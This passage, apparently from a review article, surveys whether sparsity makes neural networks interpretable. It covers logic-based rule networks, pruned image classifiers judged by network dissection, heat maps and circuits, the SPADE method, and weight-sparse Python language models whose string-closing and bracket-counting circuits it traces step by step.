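The ψ network has the strictest limit on connections, and its formulas are the least faithful. On the intensive-care task, its formula matched the network only 52% of the time, although the network was about as accurate as a decision tree. Rounding probably explains the mismatch. The ψ method treats every hidden neuron as either on or off, but the neurons output values in between, and the errors can build up as the rules are combined. Any accuracy lost to pruning cannot explain the mismatch, because fidelity compares the formula with the network after pruning.

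The entropy layer gave the shortest formulas on three of the four tasks without any weight pruning. Its formulas are short because they mention few concepts, while the layers behind the concepts can stay dense. The formulas can also leave out concepts that the network uses. For example, a concept that scores 0.4 still reaches the network at 40% of its strength but does not appear in the formula.

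Short formulas can themselves lose accuracy. Both papers also report the formulas' F1 scores, which combine the share of positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases found. On the intensive-care task, the entropy layer's formula scored 66.9, below the decision tree's 69.2 and the μ network's 71.8.

The comparison with trees is not entirely fair, because the researchers capped the trees' depth (at five levels for every task except birds) to keep the rules to a comparable length. Deeper trees might have been more accurate, but their formulas would probably have been longer. A tree's fidelity is always 100% because it makes its predictions with the rules themselves.

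### Penalising the rules themselves

A more direct approach is to build a network that is already a logical formula. *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks* (Qiao, Wang and Lin, 2021) trains a hidden layer of ANDs followed by a single OR. Each hidden neuron's bias is determined by its weights, as in Mingard's restricted network, but here the weights can have any size. The bias is 1 minus the sum of the positive weights, and the neuron is on only if its weighted inputs plus the bias equal exactly 1.

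If a neuron has weights of 0.8 and −0.3, its bias is set to 0.2 so that its largest possible total is 1. The total reaches 1 only when the first input is on and the second is off. Changing 0.8 to 5 would change the bias to −4 and leave the rule the same. The rule depends only on whether each weight is positive, negative or zero, so each nonzero weight is exactly one literal.

The penalty is the expected number of rules plus the expected number of conditions in them, calculated using random gates of the kind Louizos and colleagues introduced. If the OR neuron keeps a rule with probability 0.1 and the rule has six expected conditions, the rule adds 0.1 + 0.1 × 6 = 0.7 to the penalty. An ordinary L0 penalty would count all six conditions, even though the network will probably discard the rule.

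The next table gives accuracy in percent for three of the four datasets, followed by formula size, which is the number of rules plus the number of conditions. Column generation, RIPPER and Bayesian rule sets are other methods for learning rules.

| Method | Telescope signals | Census | Home-equity credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision rule network | 84.4; 109 | 83.0; 86 | 69.7; 14 |
| Column generation | 83.7; 113 | 82.7; 120 | 68.7; 3 |
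| RIPPER | 82.2; 189 | 81.7; 118 | 69.7; 73 |
| Bayesian rule sets | 81.4; 40 | 79.4; 17 | 69.4; 17 |
| Decision tree | 80.6; not given | 78.9; not given | 60.6; not given |
| Dense deep network | 87.1; none | 84.3; none | 70.6; none |

The decision rule network came within three percentage points of the dense network on all three datasets. Its lead over the other rule learners was often small. On the credit data, column generation came within about a point of the decision rule network, well inside the margin of error, using little more than one rule with two conditions. The trees could grow to 100 levels and probably overfitted, as Qiao and colleagues acknowledge, so they are a weak baseline.

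Penalising total size can also favour a few long rules over many short ones, which a reader might not want. On the census data, the decision rule network produced roughly six rules with an average of 13.5 conditions each, while column generation produced about 25 rules with fewer than four conditions each. The network's formula is smaller in total, but anyone checking why a particular person met a rule would have to read over three times as many conditions. Experiments with readers would be needed to establish which formula is easier to understand.

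Gradient descent can also miss the best combination of rules. Pammer, Fürnkranz and Sinnl (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, gave the same kind of AND-OR network to an integer-programming solver. Such a solver searches over the on-off choices for all the connections and can prove that a solution is optimal if it has time to finish. With *n* examples and *m* inputs, it minimises

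$$\text{errors}+0.06\sqrt{n/m}\times\text{active connections}.$$

The method matched or beat every competitor on nine standard datasets. Its average accuracy was 99.0%, compared with 97.3% for decision trees and 94.3% for RIPPER. Some of these datasets suit it unusually well. In the tic-tac-toe data, for example, the task is to tell whether one player has won, which is exactly an OR of eight ANDs, one for each line of three squares. The method reached 100% on this dataset, and the decision tree reached 93.2%.

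Pammer and colleagues call their rule sets compact but report no sizes for them, and their penalty on connections is light. On a census dataset with about 48,000 examples and 130 inputs, a connection outweighs its penalty if it corrects slightly more than one training example. Exact search from scratch reached only 80.3% accuracy on this dataset after two hours, whereas starting from RIPPER's rules gave 84.8% in five minutes. The best result, 85.5%, came from also removing 70% of the connections that RIPPER had not used, which left fewer combinations to search.

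### Where the meaning comes from

All these formulas are readable because someone gave the inputs a meaning before training. *Logic Explained Networks* names this requirement as the main limitation of its approach. In the hidden rule that Lu and colleagues used, every age and salary boundary was already a boundary between two of the network's inputs, so the network only had to select the right ones.

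When the inputs are photographs, most of the computation happens outside the formula. A dense image classifier determines whether a bird's bill is hooked, and the bird formulas do not show how. People also had to label the training photographs with hundreds of visual attributes. These labels were noisy, so the researchers replaced them with one list per species, marking an attribute as present if it appeared in at least half of that species' photographs. The formulas therefore describe a typical member of the species more than the bird in a given picture.

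A formula built from correct concepts can still work only on data like the training set. One μ network produced the rule that an image shows an even digit if it does not show a one, three, five, seven or nine. This rule has five literals and is right for any image of a single digit, but it classifies a blank image as even because all five conditions hold. It relies on every image in the dataset containing a digit, which the formula does not state. The entropy layer's formula requires exactly one even digit to be present and all other digits to be absent. It handles the blank image correctly but takes 50 literals.

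A short formula also isn't necessarily true of the world. On the intensive-care data, one μ network predicted death for patients with a stroke, high age and no atrial fibrillation (a heart rhythm disorder). Another μ network, trained to imitate a separate classifier on the same data, predicted death for patients with a stroke who did have atrial fibrillation and met two other conditions. This formula only approximately describes the second network, which itself matched the classifier on only 79% of patients.

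Formulas also vary when researchers repeat the training on different parts of the data. Both papers measured how consistently the same concepts reappeared. For the entropy layer, consistency was 100% on even and odd digits but 46% on democracies, 36% on birds and 29% on intensive care. The μ network was more consistent on birds and intensive care, at 77% and 71%. Several different sparse descriptions can fit the same task about equally well, as with Paganini and Forde's pruned digit classifiers, and a reader who sees only one can't tell that the others exist.

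## Pruned image classifiers and measures of interpretability

An ordinary image classifier takes pixels as inputs, so it has no named concepts to build a formula from. Researchers can still prune such a network and check whether it becomes easier to interpret. According to the survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning*, early work from 1988 on networks with tens to hundreds of weights described the sparse versions as more interpretable, but it was unclear whether this would hold for networks with millions or billions of weights. The answers since then have depended on whether researchers measured single neurons, heat maps or circuits.

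### Neurons that match a concept

*Network Dissection* (2017) introduced a method of the same name, which checks whether single units match concepts that people have labelled in photographs. A unit here is a filter that the network applies at every position in an image, producing a map of activations. The method keeps only the positions where the unit is unusually active (the top 0.5% over the whole dataset) and compares them with the pixels that people labelled as, say, "sky". The match is

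$$\frac{\text{pixels in both regions}}{\text{pixels in either region}}.$$

*Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019) counted a unit as interpretable if this ratio exceeded 0.05. This is a low threshold, since a unit that marks 100 pixels and a concept that covers 100 need to share only 10. Together they cover 190 pixels, and 10/190 is about 0.053.

Frankle and Bau pruned a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They used the refined lottery ticket method and removed 20% of the remaining weights in each round. This deletes connections but keeps every unit, so the pruned network could have as many interpretable units as the original. They examined the 2,048 units in the last group of layers. The number of these that matched a concept, and the number of different concepts matched, stayed roughly level for eight rounds, until 16.8% of the weights remained, and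 accuracy also held until then. Both counts declined as further pruning reduced accuracy, and objects and scenes were more likely to disappear than simpler concepts.

Removing the weights that were unnecessary for accuracy therefore neither lowered nor raised the number of units that matched a concept. Individual units did change, though. With 11% of the weights left, nearly 80% of the units that originally matched a concept still matched one, and about 70% of those matched the same one, so only a little over half kept their original concept.

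*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the method itself. Even in a ResNet, only a small fraction of units overlap with any concept by more than 4%, and only about a quarter of the labelled concepts match any unit. A match doesn't show that the network uses the unit to recognise the concept; showing that would require ablation. A polysemantic unit can also pass the test, since one match is enough. The method also ignores the connections between units, which pruning changes.

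Newer work shows that the effects of retraining can be mistaken for effects of pruning. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned and retrained a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and passes information between them. As a control, Zhang gave an unpruned copy the same extra training. For each class, Zhang took the 50 neurons in the last block that mattered most and measured how well each separated that class from other images, on a scale from 0.5 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfectly). The average was 0.853 in the original network, 0.791 in the network pruned to 70% sparsity, and 0.773 in the control. The extra training had therefore made the neurons less selective, and pruning had slightly reduced that loss. In a second vision transformer, pruning made the neurons less selective even relative to the control, so these results don't show a consistent benefit either.

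### A machine in place of human judges

Network dissection can identify only concepts in its labelled dataset. Another approach tests whether people can predict what activates a unit. Participants see photographs that activate the unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, and choose which of two new photographs activates it more. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) collected over 130,000 such responses and found no meaningful relation between how sparsely a unit activates and how easy it is to interpret, although one might expect a unit that responds to something very specific to be easier.

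Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), replaced the participants with a program that rates the similarity of two images. For each new photograph, it calculates $\Delta$, the average similarity to the strongly activating examples minus the average similarity to the weakly activating ones. The estimated probability of choosing correctly is

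$$p=\sigma\big(\alpha(\Delta_+-\Delta_-)\big),$$

where $\Delta_+$ belongs to the photograph that really activates the unit more, $\Delta_-$ belongs to the other, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ is a constant fitted to human results. The average over 20 such choices is the machine interpretability score, and 0.5 is what guessing would give. The scores correlated with human results at 0.80 across units, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that the noise in the human data allows.

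In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, von Rad and Seuffert (2024) applied this score to GoogLeNet, another image classifier. They removed individual weights, whole filters or input channels, with and without retraining. The correlation between the share pruned and the score was 0.092, so pruning accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the score. GoogLeNet left little room to detect an improvement, however, because it ranked as the most interpretable of the 835 vision models that Zimmermann and colleagues compared.

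Von Rad and Seuffert also found high scores in pruned networks that they had not retrained, including some with 0.1% accuracy, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Zimmermann and colleagues similarly found that a ResNet-50's score was above 0.5 before training began, apparently because many units responded to colour. The score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training data and then fell as accuracy improved. More accurate models also tended to have lower scores across the 835 models.

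A likely explanation is that training first produces simple detectors for colours and basic shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones. The score is high when it is easy to guess what the units respond to, regardless of how the network uses them. A network of only colour detectors could score well and still be useless. If heavy pruning raised this score, it might only mean that the network had lost its more sophisticated units.

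### Heat maps before and after pruning

Several studies instead evaluate heat maps, which highlight the pixels that contributed most to a prediction. In *Less is More*, Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2023) showed workers on an online platform heat maps from VGG-16 and from versions with a half, a quarter, an eighth and a thirty-second of its weights. In some of the 37,500 tasks, workers chose which of two maps looked more reasonable, while other tasks had a correct answer. Halving the number of weights improved results on both kinds of task, as well as the network's accuracy, but heavier compression made the explanations worse. The workers never saw the network's internal computation, so a map could look more reasonable to them without being more faithful to that computation.

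In *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) extended the question to two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50) and two vision transformers (ViT-B/32 and Swin). They pruned each network in 20% steps and measured how much of the heat in its heatmaps fell inside the outline of the labelled object. Both the maps and the accuracy improved at about 15% sparsity in ResNet-18 and 26% in ResNet-50. Swin improved partially at 50%, though one type of map got worse, and ViT-B/32 did not improve. Because the study compared four networks, several types of map and many levels of sparsity, some of these improvements could be due to chance.

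This measure assumes that a good explanation highlights the object. If a network recognises cows by the grass around them, a faithful map should highlight the grass and would therefore score badly. In the ResNets, scores held steady or rose even as heavy pruning reduced accuracy.

Cassano and colleagues also tested object discovery, in which a program locates objects without labels. The program finds an image patch whose features resemble few others, adds similar patches, and draws a box around them. ResNet-18 did best at 85% sparsity, a much higher sparsity than was best for its heat maps. ViT-B/32 had peaks at 40%, 60% and 90%, and its performance collapsed above 95%. This test measures how useful the features are to another program, and a person might still find them hard to understand.

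Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, found that the best level of pruning for a network depended on the measure of interpretability. Their ResNet-18 sorted images into ten classes with about 84% accuracy, both before pruning and at 70% sparsity. Light pruning made its heat maps more concentrated, and they looked clearest at 10–30% sparsity. To test the maps' faithfulness, the researchers removed the highlighted pixels and measured how quickly accuracy fell. One type of map was most faithful by this test at 20% sparsity, and another at 50–70%, where the maps looked noisier.

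The researchers also grouped image patches that produced similar activations into "concepts". For parachutes, the unpruned network's main concept was brightly coloured canopies against the sky. From 30% sparsity, the groups increasingly mixed canopies with water, fabric folds and other textures, and by 70% most were mixed or irrelevant. This change could not be detected from the network's accuracy. The researchers compared the concepts by their own interpretation and for only one class, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

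Tests that remove pixels have a more serious problem, which is that a pruned network can score better just because it is more fragile. Zhang found that a pruned vision transformer loses confidence faster when the highlighted pixels are removed, which would normally indicate a better map. But it also loses confidence faster when pixels are removed in random order. It is therefore more useful to measure how much more damage the map's order does than a random order. This difference was 0.18 in the original network, 0.14 at 70% sparsity and only 0.01 at 90%. Zhang also replaced a random 10% of internal activations with their averages. The original network kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70% sparse one about half, and the 90% sparse one almost none.

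Suwal and colleagues report no comparison with random removal, so part of their gain in faithfulness could come from the pruned networks' fragility. The same caution applies to *A Study on the Faithfulness of Feature Attribution Explanations* (2025), in which Demetriou, Sananikone and colleagues removed image regions to test networks that estimate depth, label objects and predict the angles of surfaces. Faithfulness changed little up to about 90% sparsity when they pruned individual weights, but tended to fall at lower sparsity when they pruned whole filters.

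### Fewer weights, but no smaller circuits

Heat maps show little of the steps inside a network, so Zhang also compared circuits, which are closer to what a person would have to trace. For each of 100 classes, Zhang searched for a small set of nodes that could reproduce the network's own decision about whether an image belonged to that class, with every other node fixed at its average. The 74,160 nodes include neurons, attention heads and several other internal activations.

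A circuit can be small because the network is simple or because the circuit is a poor copy of it. For each class, Zhang therefore trimmed the networks' circuits until they all matched their own networks equally well. Layer normalisation, which rescales activations, can also amplify the few nodes that remain when most are fixed. This can make a circuit look more capable than it is, so Zhang limited this amplification.

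The table also includes a modularity gap. A network is more modular when its neurons divide more cleanly into groups, with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. The gap measures how much more modular the network is than it would be if the same weights were shuffled.

| Measure | Original | Unpruned, extra training | 70% zeros | 90% zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 83.7 | 81.6 | 80.4 | 61.5 |
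| Modularity gap | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Circuit size (% of nodes) | 15.0 | 0.24 points above original | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| Circuit's share of nonzero weights (%) | 22.8 | not given | 24.2 | 24.9 |

Pruning made the weights much more modular, but it did not reduce the number of nodes in the circuits. An average circuit in the original network has about 11,000 nodes, and pruning added several hundred. The circuits did have fewer weights, about three times fewer at 70% sparsity and nine times fewer at 90%. But deleting 70% of all weights at random would make any fixed set of connections about 3.3 times smaller. The circuits shrank slightly less than that, so they made up a larger share of the remaining weights.

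Most circuits also overlap, and pruning did not separate them. At 90% sparsity, the core nodes, which appear in nearly every class's circuit, made up a slightly larger share of the average circuit than before pruning. Someone trying to understand one class would still have to study many nodes that also serve other classes.

The evidence that pruning doesn't shrink circuits is stronger than the evidence that it enlarges them. When Zhang replaced the nodes outside a circuit with their values on other images instead of their averages, circuits at 70% sparsity were still larger than those in the original network, but at 90% there was no clear difference. A stronger penalty on circuit size reduced the original network's circuits to 7.5% of the nodes, so the absolute sizes depend on the search. Zhang studied only two closely related vision transformers and pruned both after ordinary training. Zhang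 suggests that training with sparse weights might organise the computation around the few connections available.

### Where the zeros fall

Zhang's restoration experiment shows how much the position of the zeros matters. Zhang deleted 70% of the weights in one step, without retraining, and then restored a few percent of them. Restoring weights inside a class's original circuit undid 93% of the total damage to the network's predictions for the classes tested. Restoring the same number of weights between randomly chosen nodes, or inside other classes' circuits, left the same share of zeros but undid at most 42% of the damage. Pruning reduced accuracy on American alligators from 92% to 48%, and restoring the class's own circuit brought it back to 92%.

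Position also affects how easy a network is to draw and read. In 2020, researchers pruned a small classifier of handwritten digits and drew every remaining arithmetic operation as a graph. The original network had 784 input pixels, two hidden layers of 32 neurons each and ten outputs, with 26,432 weights. Pruning left 539 weights, about 2%, and reduced accuracy on test digits from just over 95% to 90.5%. The graph had 963 nodes and 1,173 edges, and was still too tangled to give much insight.

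They next pruned only the later layers and left the first dense. Accuracy was 93.5%. The network kept 95% of its weights, because most of them (25,088) are in the first layer, but it was still easier to read. Each first-layer neuron has one weight per pixel, so a single picture can show all 784 of its weights, with colours for positive and negative values. Thirty-two such pictures replace 25,088 connections. Only a few connections remained after the first layer, and the graph for each digit fitted in one small diagram.

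The diagrams showed, for example, that the output for the digit 2 was a constant, so the network chose 2 only when the outputs for all the other digits fell below it. They also showed that the network rejected 0 for an image of a 1 because of the ink in the middle. Because the first layer was dense, it was harder to say what shape each picture detected than in the sparser network. The researchers judged for themselves which graph was clearer and did not test this on other readers.

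Pruning helped readability most in the later layers because no picture could summarise the connections there. People could already read the first layer's weights at a glance because they were arranged like the pixels. Removing most of those weights saved little reading and reduced accuracy. A count of nonzero weights ignores this difference between layers, so it ranks these two networks in the wrong order for readability.

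The number of weights can mislead even more in convolutional networks, which use the same weights at many positions. The researchers pruned one such network to 187 weights, and its accuracy was then only 80%. A single weight in its first layer was still used in 676 calculations, one for each position of the filter, and the graph for the digit 7 alone had 1,659 nodes. Someone who studies the filter as a repeated pattern has far less to read than someone who draws every connection. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how much there is to read until one chooses how to display them.

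### Pruning for one image at a time

The best positions for the zeros can also differ from one image to the next. Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues (2023), in *SPADE*, prune a network afresh for each image they want to explain, and leave the original network unchanged. They first make altered copies of the image by cropping it, changing its colours or hiding parts of it. For each layer, they record the inputs $X$ and outputs $Y$ that these copies produce, then look for a sparse set of weights $\tilde W$ that gives nearly the same outputs:

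$$\min_{\tilde W}\;\lVert \tilde W X-Y\rVert^2,\qquad \text{with a fixed share of zeros in }\tilde W.$$

They then apply an ordinary explanation method, such as a heat map, to the sparse copy. Suppose a neuron responds to both cats' paws and parts of cars. On a photograph of a cat, the connections that detect cars contribute almost nothing, so pruning can delete them. The remaining connections show only the neuron's response to the cat. The researchers think this is probably why the method works, but they have not established it.

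To test the heat maps against a known cause, they trained a ResNet-50 to misclassify images containing certain emoji, which a correct map should then highlight. SPADE raised the average accuracy of ten types of heat map on this test from 91.0% to 96.6%, where chance is 50%. An earlier method that makes the final layer sparse once, for all images, reached 91.5%. On ordinary photographs, a faster version of SPADE improved eight of the ten types and made two worse in a test that adds the most important pixels first.

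Soltani Moakhar and colleagues also asked 24 volunteers to interpret neurons in 746 tasks. Each task showed a misclassified photograph with two marked regions and a synthetic image that strongly activated one neuron. The volunteers had to choose which region activated that neuron. They chose correctly 56.7% of the time with images from the original network and 69.8% with images from the sparse copy. Most of the gain came from a drop in "can't tell" answers from 22.9% to 12.6%, while wrong answers fell from 20.4% to 17.8%. Another heat-map method, applied to the original network, determined which region counted as correct, and it could be wrong.

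SPADE supports the claim that a sparse copy of a network can help explain a single decision, which is narrower than the claim that sparse networks are easier to understand. Each photograph needs its own copy, because a connection that is irrelevant to recognizing a cat may be essential for recognizing a car. Together, the copies might use every weight in the original network, so explaining individual decisions this way doesn't make the network as a whole any simpler.

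## Language models trained with almost all weights at zero

Gao and colleagues made language models sparse during training, whereas Zhang's vision transformers were trained normally and made sparse afterwards. Gao and colleagues released their work in November 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They look for circuits that work on every example of a task, while SPADE explains one image at a time.

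### Keeping only the largest weights

The models are small transformers similar to OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019). A transformer splits text into tokens, short pieces such as a word or a punctuation mark, and keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream for each token. Each position in the list is a channel. Attention heads and layers of neurons read from some channels and add their results to others. Most of the models had eight layers and 2,048 channels. Their training data consisted of 10 billion tokens of especially simple, repetitive Python code and 25 billion tokens closer to ordinary Python, all written by larger OpenAI models.

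Each training step updates all the weights as usual. The method then keeps the weights with the largest magnitudes in each matrix and sets the rest to zero, keeping the same fraction in every matrix. Suppose it keeps three weights out of four, and the four are 0.80, −0.50, 0.05 and 0. If the update changes them to 0.79, −0.51, 0.04 and 0.06, the method sets the third to zero and keeps the fourth. A removed connection can return because the update still computes a gradient for every weight, including the zeros.

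Training starts with a dense network. The number of nonzero weights then falls linearly over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. In the sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 weights remain nonzero. Each neuron keeps at least four connections, a rule meant to stop neurons from becoming permanently inactive. Gao and colleagues found that this rule made predictions slightly worse, and they are not sure they would use it again. They also tried Louizos and colleagues' random gates, with two changes to make them more stable, and got a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity than with the method above.

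One part of the model stays dense, a table that adjusts the prediction based only on the most recent token, so the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens commonly follow which. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, more than all the nonzero weights elsewhere in the sparsest models. It is still easy to read because each entry concerns one pair of tokens. The dense first layer of the digit classifier was readable for a similar reason.

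### More neurons for the same number of weights

Since the designer chooses how many weights to keep, the model can be made wider without adding nonzero weights. For example, a matrix that connects 1,024 channels to 4,096 neurons has about 4.2 million entries, and keeping 40,960 of them gives each neuron an average of ten connections. Doubling the number of both channels and neurons raises the number of entries to about 16.8 million. If the method still keeps 40,960, each neuron has an average of five connections.

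The wider model has the same L0 as the narrow one, but its nonzero weights can go in more places. Quadrupling the number of possible positions adds about two bits to the description of each nonzero weight's position, or roughly 82,000 bits for this matrix. The extra room means that two concepts that had to share a neuron in the narrow model can each have their own in the wide one.

Gao and colleagues trained models with between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights. Counting zeros, the models had between 7.4 million and 1.9 billion weights.

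### Twenty tasks with two answers

To compare the models, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the next token of some Python code must be one of two options. The examples come in pairs that differ only in the detail that decides the answer. Five of the tasks are:

| Task | The two options | What decides between them |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | `')` or `")` | The opening quotation mark |
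| Closing a list | `]` or `]]` | Whether the list is inside another list |
| Using a variable | `.add` or `+=` | Whether the variable is a set or a string |
| Writing a loop | `in` or `:` | Whether it is a "for" or a "while" loop |
| Opening a file | `'r'` or `'w'` | Whether the file's name suggests reading or writing |

For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which typically means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Each node in a circuit is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single read from or write to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The smallest possible circuit through a layer of neurons reads one channel into one neuron and writes the result to one channel, which makes three nodes and two edges. A model's score is the geometric mean of the number of edges in its circuits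 for the 20 tasks, which keeps one huge circuit from dominating the score.

### Learning which nodes to remove

A model has far too many nodes to test every subset, so Gao and colleagues used gradient descent to find the circuit. The model's weights stay fixed during this search. Only a set of switches changes, one for each node:

1. Each node *i* gets an adjustable number $\tau_i$ between −1 and 1. If $\tau_i$ is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise its value stays fixed at its average over the training text, for every prompt and every token. The initial values are usually a little above zero, so nearly all nodes start in the circuit.

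2. The model runs on 64 pairs of examples with the switches in their current positions. The search tries to lower

$$\text{task loss}+c\times(\text{number of nodes switched on}).$$

3. Like the L0 penalty, a switch has no useful slope. When the search calculates slopes, it therefore pretends that the switch is a smooth S-shaped curve. The model itself still runs with nodes fully on or fully off.

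4. The search moves each $\tau_i$ a small step and repeats. Nodes that matter for the task get pushed up, and the penalty pushes the rest down until they switch off.

5. At the end, a further search adjusts the number of nodes until the loss just meets the target. The circuit's probabilities are often badly scaled by then, so the method also fits one multiplier and one offset for its final outputs.

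The penalty $c$ started at about 0.0001. At that value, removing nodes is worthwhile if it raises the task loss by less than 0.0001 per node removed.

The result depends heavily on $c$ and seven other settings, so an automatic tuner ran the procedure 256 times for each combination of model and task, or 5,120 times per model across the 20 tasks. The early runs were generally poor and the later ones much better. Learning the switches produced much smaller circuits than a simpler method that ranks nodes by their estimated effect on the loss. The circuits still included some nodes that did almost nothing, which the researchers had to remove by hand before studying a circuit. The search also penalises nodes, although the final score counts edges, and Gao and colleagues write that removing edges directly would be better.

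They preferred averages to activation patching, a common alternative that replaces a node's value with its value on the other example in the pair. Their reason was that in the task about sets and strings, both examples in a pair use the same variable name. Patching would leave a node that carries the name unchanged, so the part of the model that copies the name would seem not to matter. Patching gave better scores in early experiments, but the circuits it found were unsatisfying to read.

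### Circuit size and capability

At equal loss on ordinary Python code, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model. The ratio was roughly the same whether the circuits had to be very accurate or only approximate.

Counting edges somewhat favours the sparse model. If a circuit keeps 50 channels and 50 neurons that take input from them, a dense layer has 2,500 edges between the two groups. In a layer with 1 weight in 100 nonzero, 50 channels and 50 neurons picked at random would have only about 25. The factor of 16 therefore doesn't show that the sparse circuits have 16 times fewer nodes, and Zhang's pruned networks show that the number of weights in a circuit can fall a long way while the number of nodes stays the same. But a reader has to trace the edges, and the sparse circuits have far fewer of them.

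Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed total size made its circuits smaller and its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. Barez and colleagues take this as a sign that increasing size and sparsity together may make models both capable and readable. Longer training improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

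The well-known nine-edge circuit is much smaller than the average circuit in the models that Gao and colleagues used to study scaling, where the averages ranged from several hundred to a few thousand edges.

As in the quotation example, a model's loss on a task rose severely when Gao and colleagues removed the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the model working. Removing larger circuits did slightly more damage. The test is evidence against a complete backup elsewhere in the model, since a backup would have preserved performance. It cannot show that a person's account of what the nodes do is right, and *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* disputes that the circuits match the model's real computation at all.

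### Closing a string, step by step

Gao and colleagues then studied three circuits by hand. The one that closes strings is the cleanest, and one can follow it through a single line of code. Suppose the model has read

`print("circuits are small`

and has to choose between `")` and `')`. The tokenizer, which divides the text into tokens, treats the opening bracket and quotation mark as one token, `("`.

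The token `("` puts a signal in one residual channel, whereas `('` would put it in another. The circuit's two neurons in the first layer read these channels. The quote detector makes channel 985 positive, and the neuron that records the quote type makes channel 460 positive for a double quote.

The next relevant step is in layer 10, where an attention head has to bring this information to the end of the line. An attention head computes a key and a value for each token, and a query for the current token. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and averages the values weighted by those shares. Here the query is always roughly the same positive number, the key comes from channel 985, and the value from channel 460.

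With invented numbers, say the score is 8 at `("` and 0 at nine other tokens. Each share is proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, so the opening mark gets

$$\frac{e^8}{e^8+9}\approx 99.7\%.$$

If the value is +1 at `("` and 0 elsewhere, the head's output is 0.997. The head writes this to channel 83, where a positive number makes `")` more likely. If the string had opened with `('`, the value would have been −1, the output −0.997 and the prediction `')`. The words inside the string make no difference, because their keys are close to zero.

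The circuit uses only five residual channels, two neurons and one attention head. It has 12 nodes because each read from or write to a channel counts separately, as do the head's query, key and value.

Gao and colleagues also checked some of this on ordinary code, beyond the task's own examples. Channel 83 is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero outside strings, though they chose it as an unusually clean case. Fixing the query at a constant everywhere did less than a fifth as much damage as removing it, so describing the query as constant is good but not perfect.

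These neurons and attention channels have 41 connections, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think 41 is few enough that someone could have found the circuit by tracing the connections, without knowing the task in advance.

### Counting brackets, and a failure on long lists

The second circuit decides whether to close a list with `]` or `]]`. It uses a cruder method than counting how deeply the list is nested, although the model's answers on short examples look like the result of counting.

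The token `[` writes to three residual channels, and a value channel in layer 2 detects open brackets by adding them up. The attention head that uses this detector has almost no query, so it attends nearly equally to all tokens. It therefore averages the detector over the text so far and writes the result to channel 1249. A head in layer 4 then applies a threshold to this average. It has an attention sink, a fixed extra score that absorbs the head's attention when no token scores higher. If the average is low, the sink takes nearly all the attention and the head outputs almost nothing. Once the average is high enough, the tokens outscore the sink, and the head writes a positive number that makes `]]` more likely.

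An average depends on the length of the text as well as on the number of brackets. Suppose the detector is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the head switches on above 0.075:

| Text so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.050 | `]` | `]` |
| Short nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.100 | `]]` | `]]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 60 | 0.033 | `]` | `]]` |
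| Flat list after a comment containing `[` | 2 | 26 | 0.077 | `]]` | `]` |

The numbers are invented, but Gao and colleagues predicted both mistakes from the circuit and then found them in the full model. As they made nested lists longer, the signal in channel 1249 weakened and the model began closing the lists with a single bracket. When they put a comment ending in an unmatched `[` above a flat list, the model closed the list with `]]`. This attack also worked on dense models of similar ability, so the weakness is not a by-product of sparse training.

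This is the paper's best evidence that reading a circuit can be worth the effort. "Counts nesting depth" is a sensible short description of what the model does on the task, and it would have predicted the right answer in all four rows. Only the explanation of how the model does the task predicts where that description fails.

This explanation is less complete than the one for strings. The simplified diagram has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but the six channels involved have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues also left out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in the last layer, which have another 1,217 connections, because these seemed to repeat or amplify what the circuit already did. To compensate for the missing parts, they scaled up two of the remaining signals.

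They warn that such rescaling can hide superposition, and tested whether it was fair here. When they replaced one layer-3 signal with a multiple of the layer-2 signal it seemed to copy, the loss rose by about a sixth as much as when they set the layer-3 signal to zero. The signal they replaced was therefore mostly redundant, but nobody has explained the remainder. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task.

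### Tracking the type of a variable

In the third task, the code creates a variable `current` as either a set (`current = set()`) or an empty string (`current = ""`). Many lines later, the model has to follow `current` with `.add` if it is a set and `+=` if it is a string.

The model seems to solve this in two hops. When it reads `set()`, a head in layer 4 attends to recent tokens and copies the name `current` to that position, which labels `set()` with the variable it belongs to. When `current` appears again, a head in layer 6 uses the name as its query and finds the matching label. The head then copies the information that the token was `set()`, which is enough for the model to choose `.add`.

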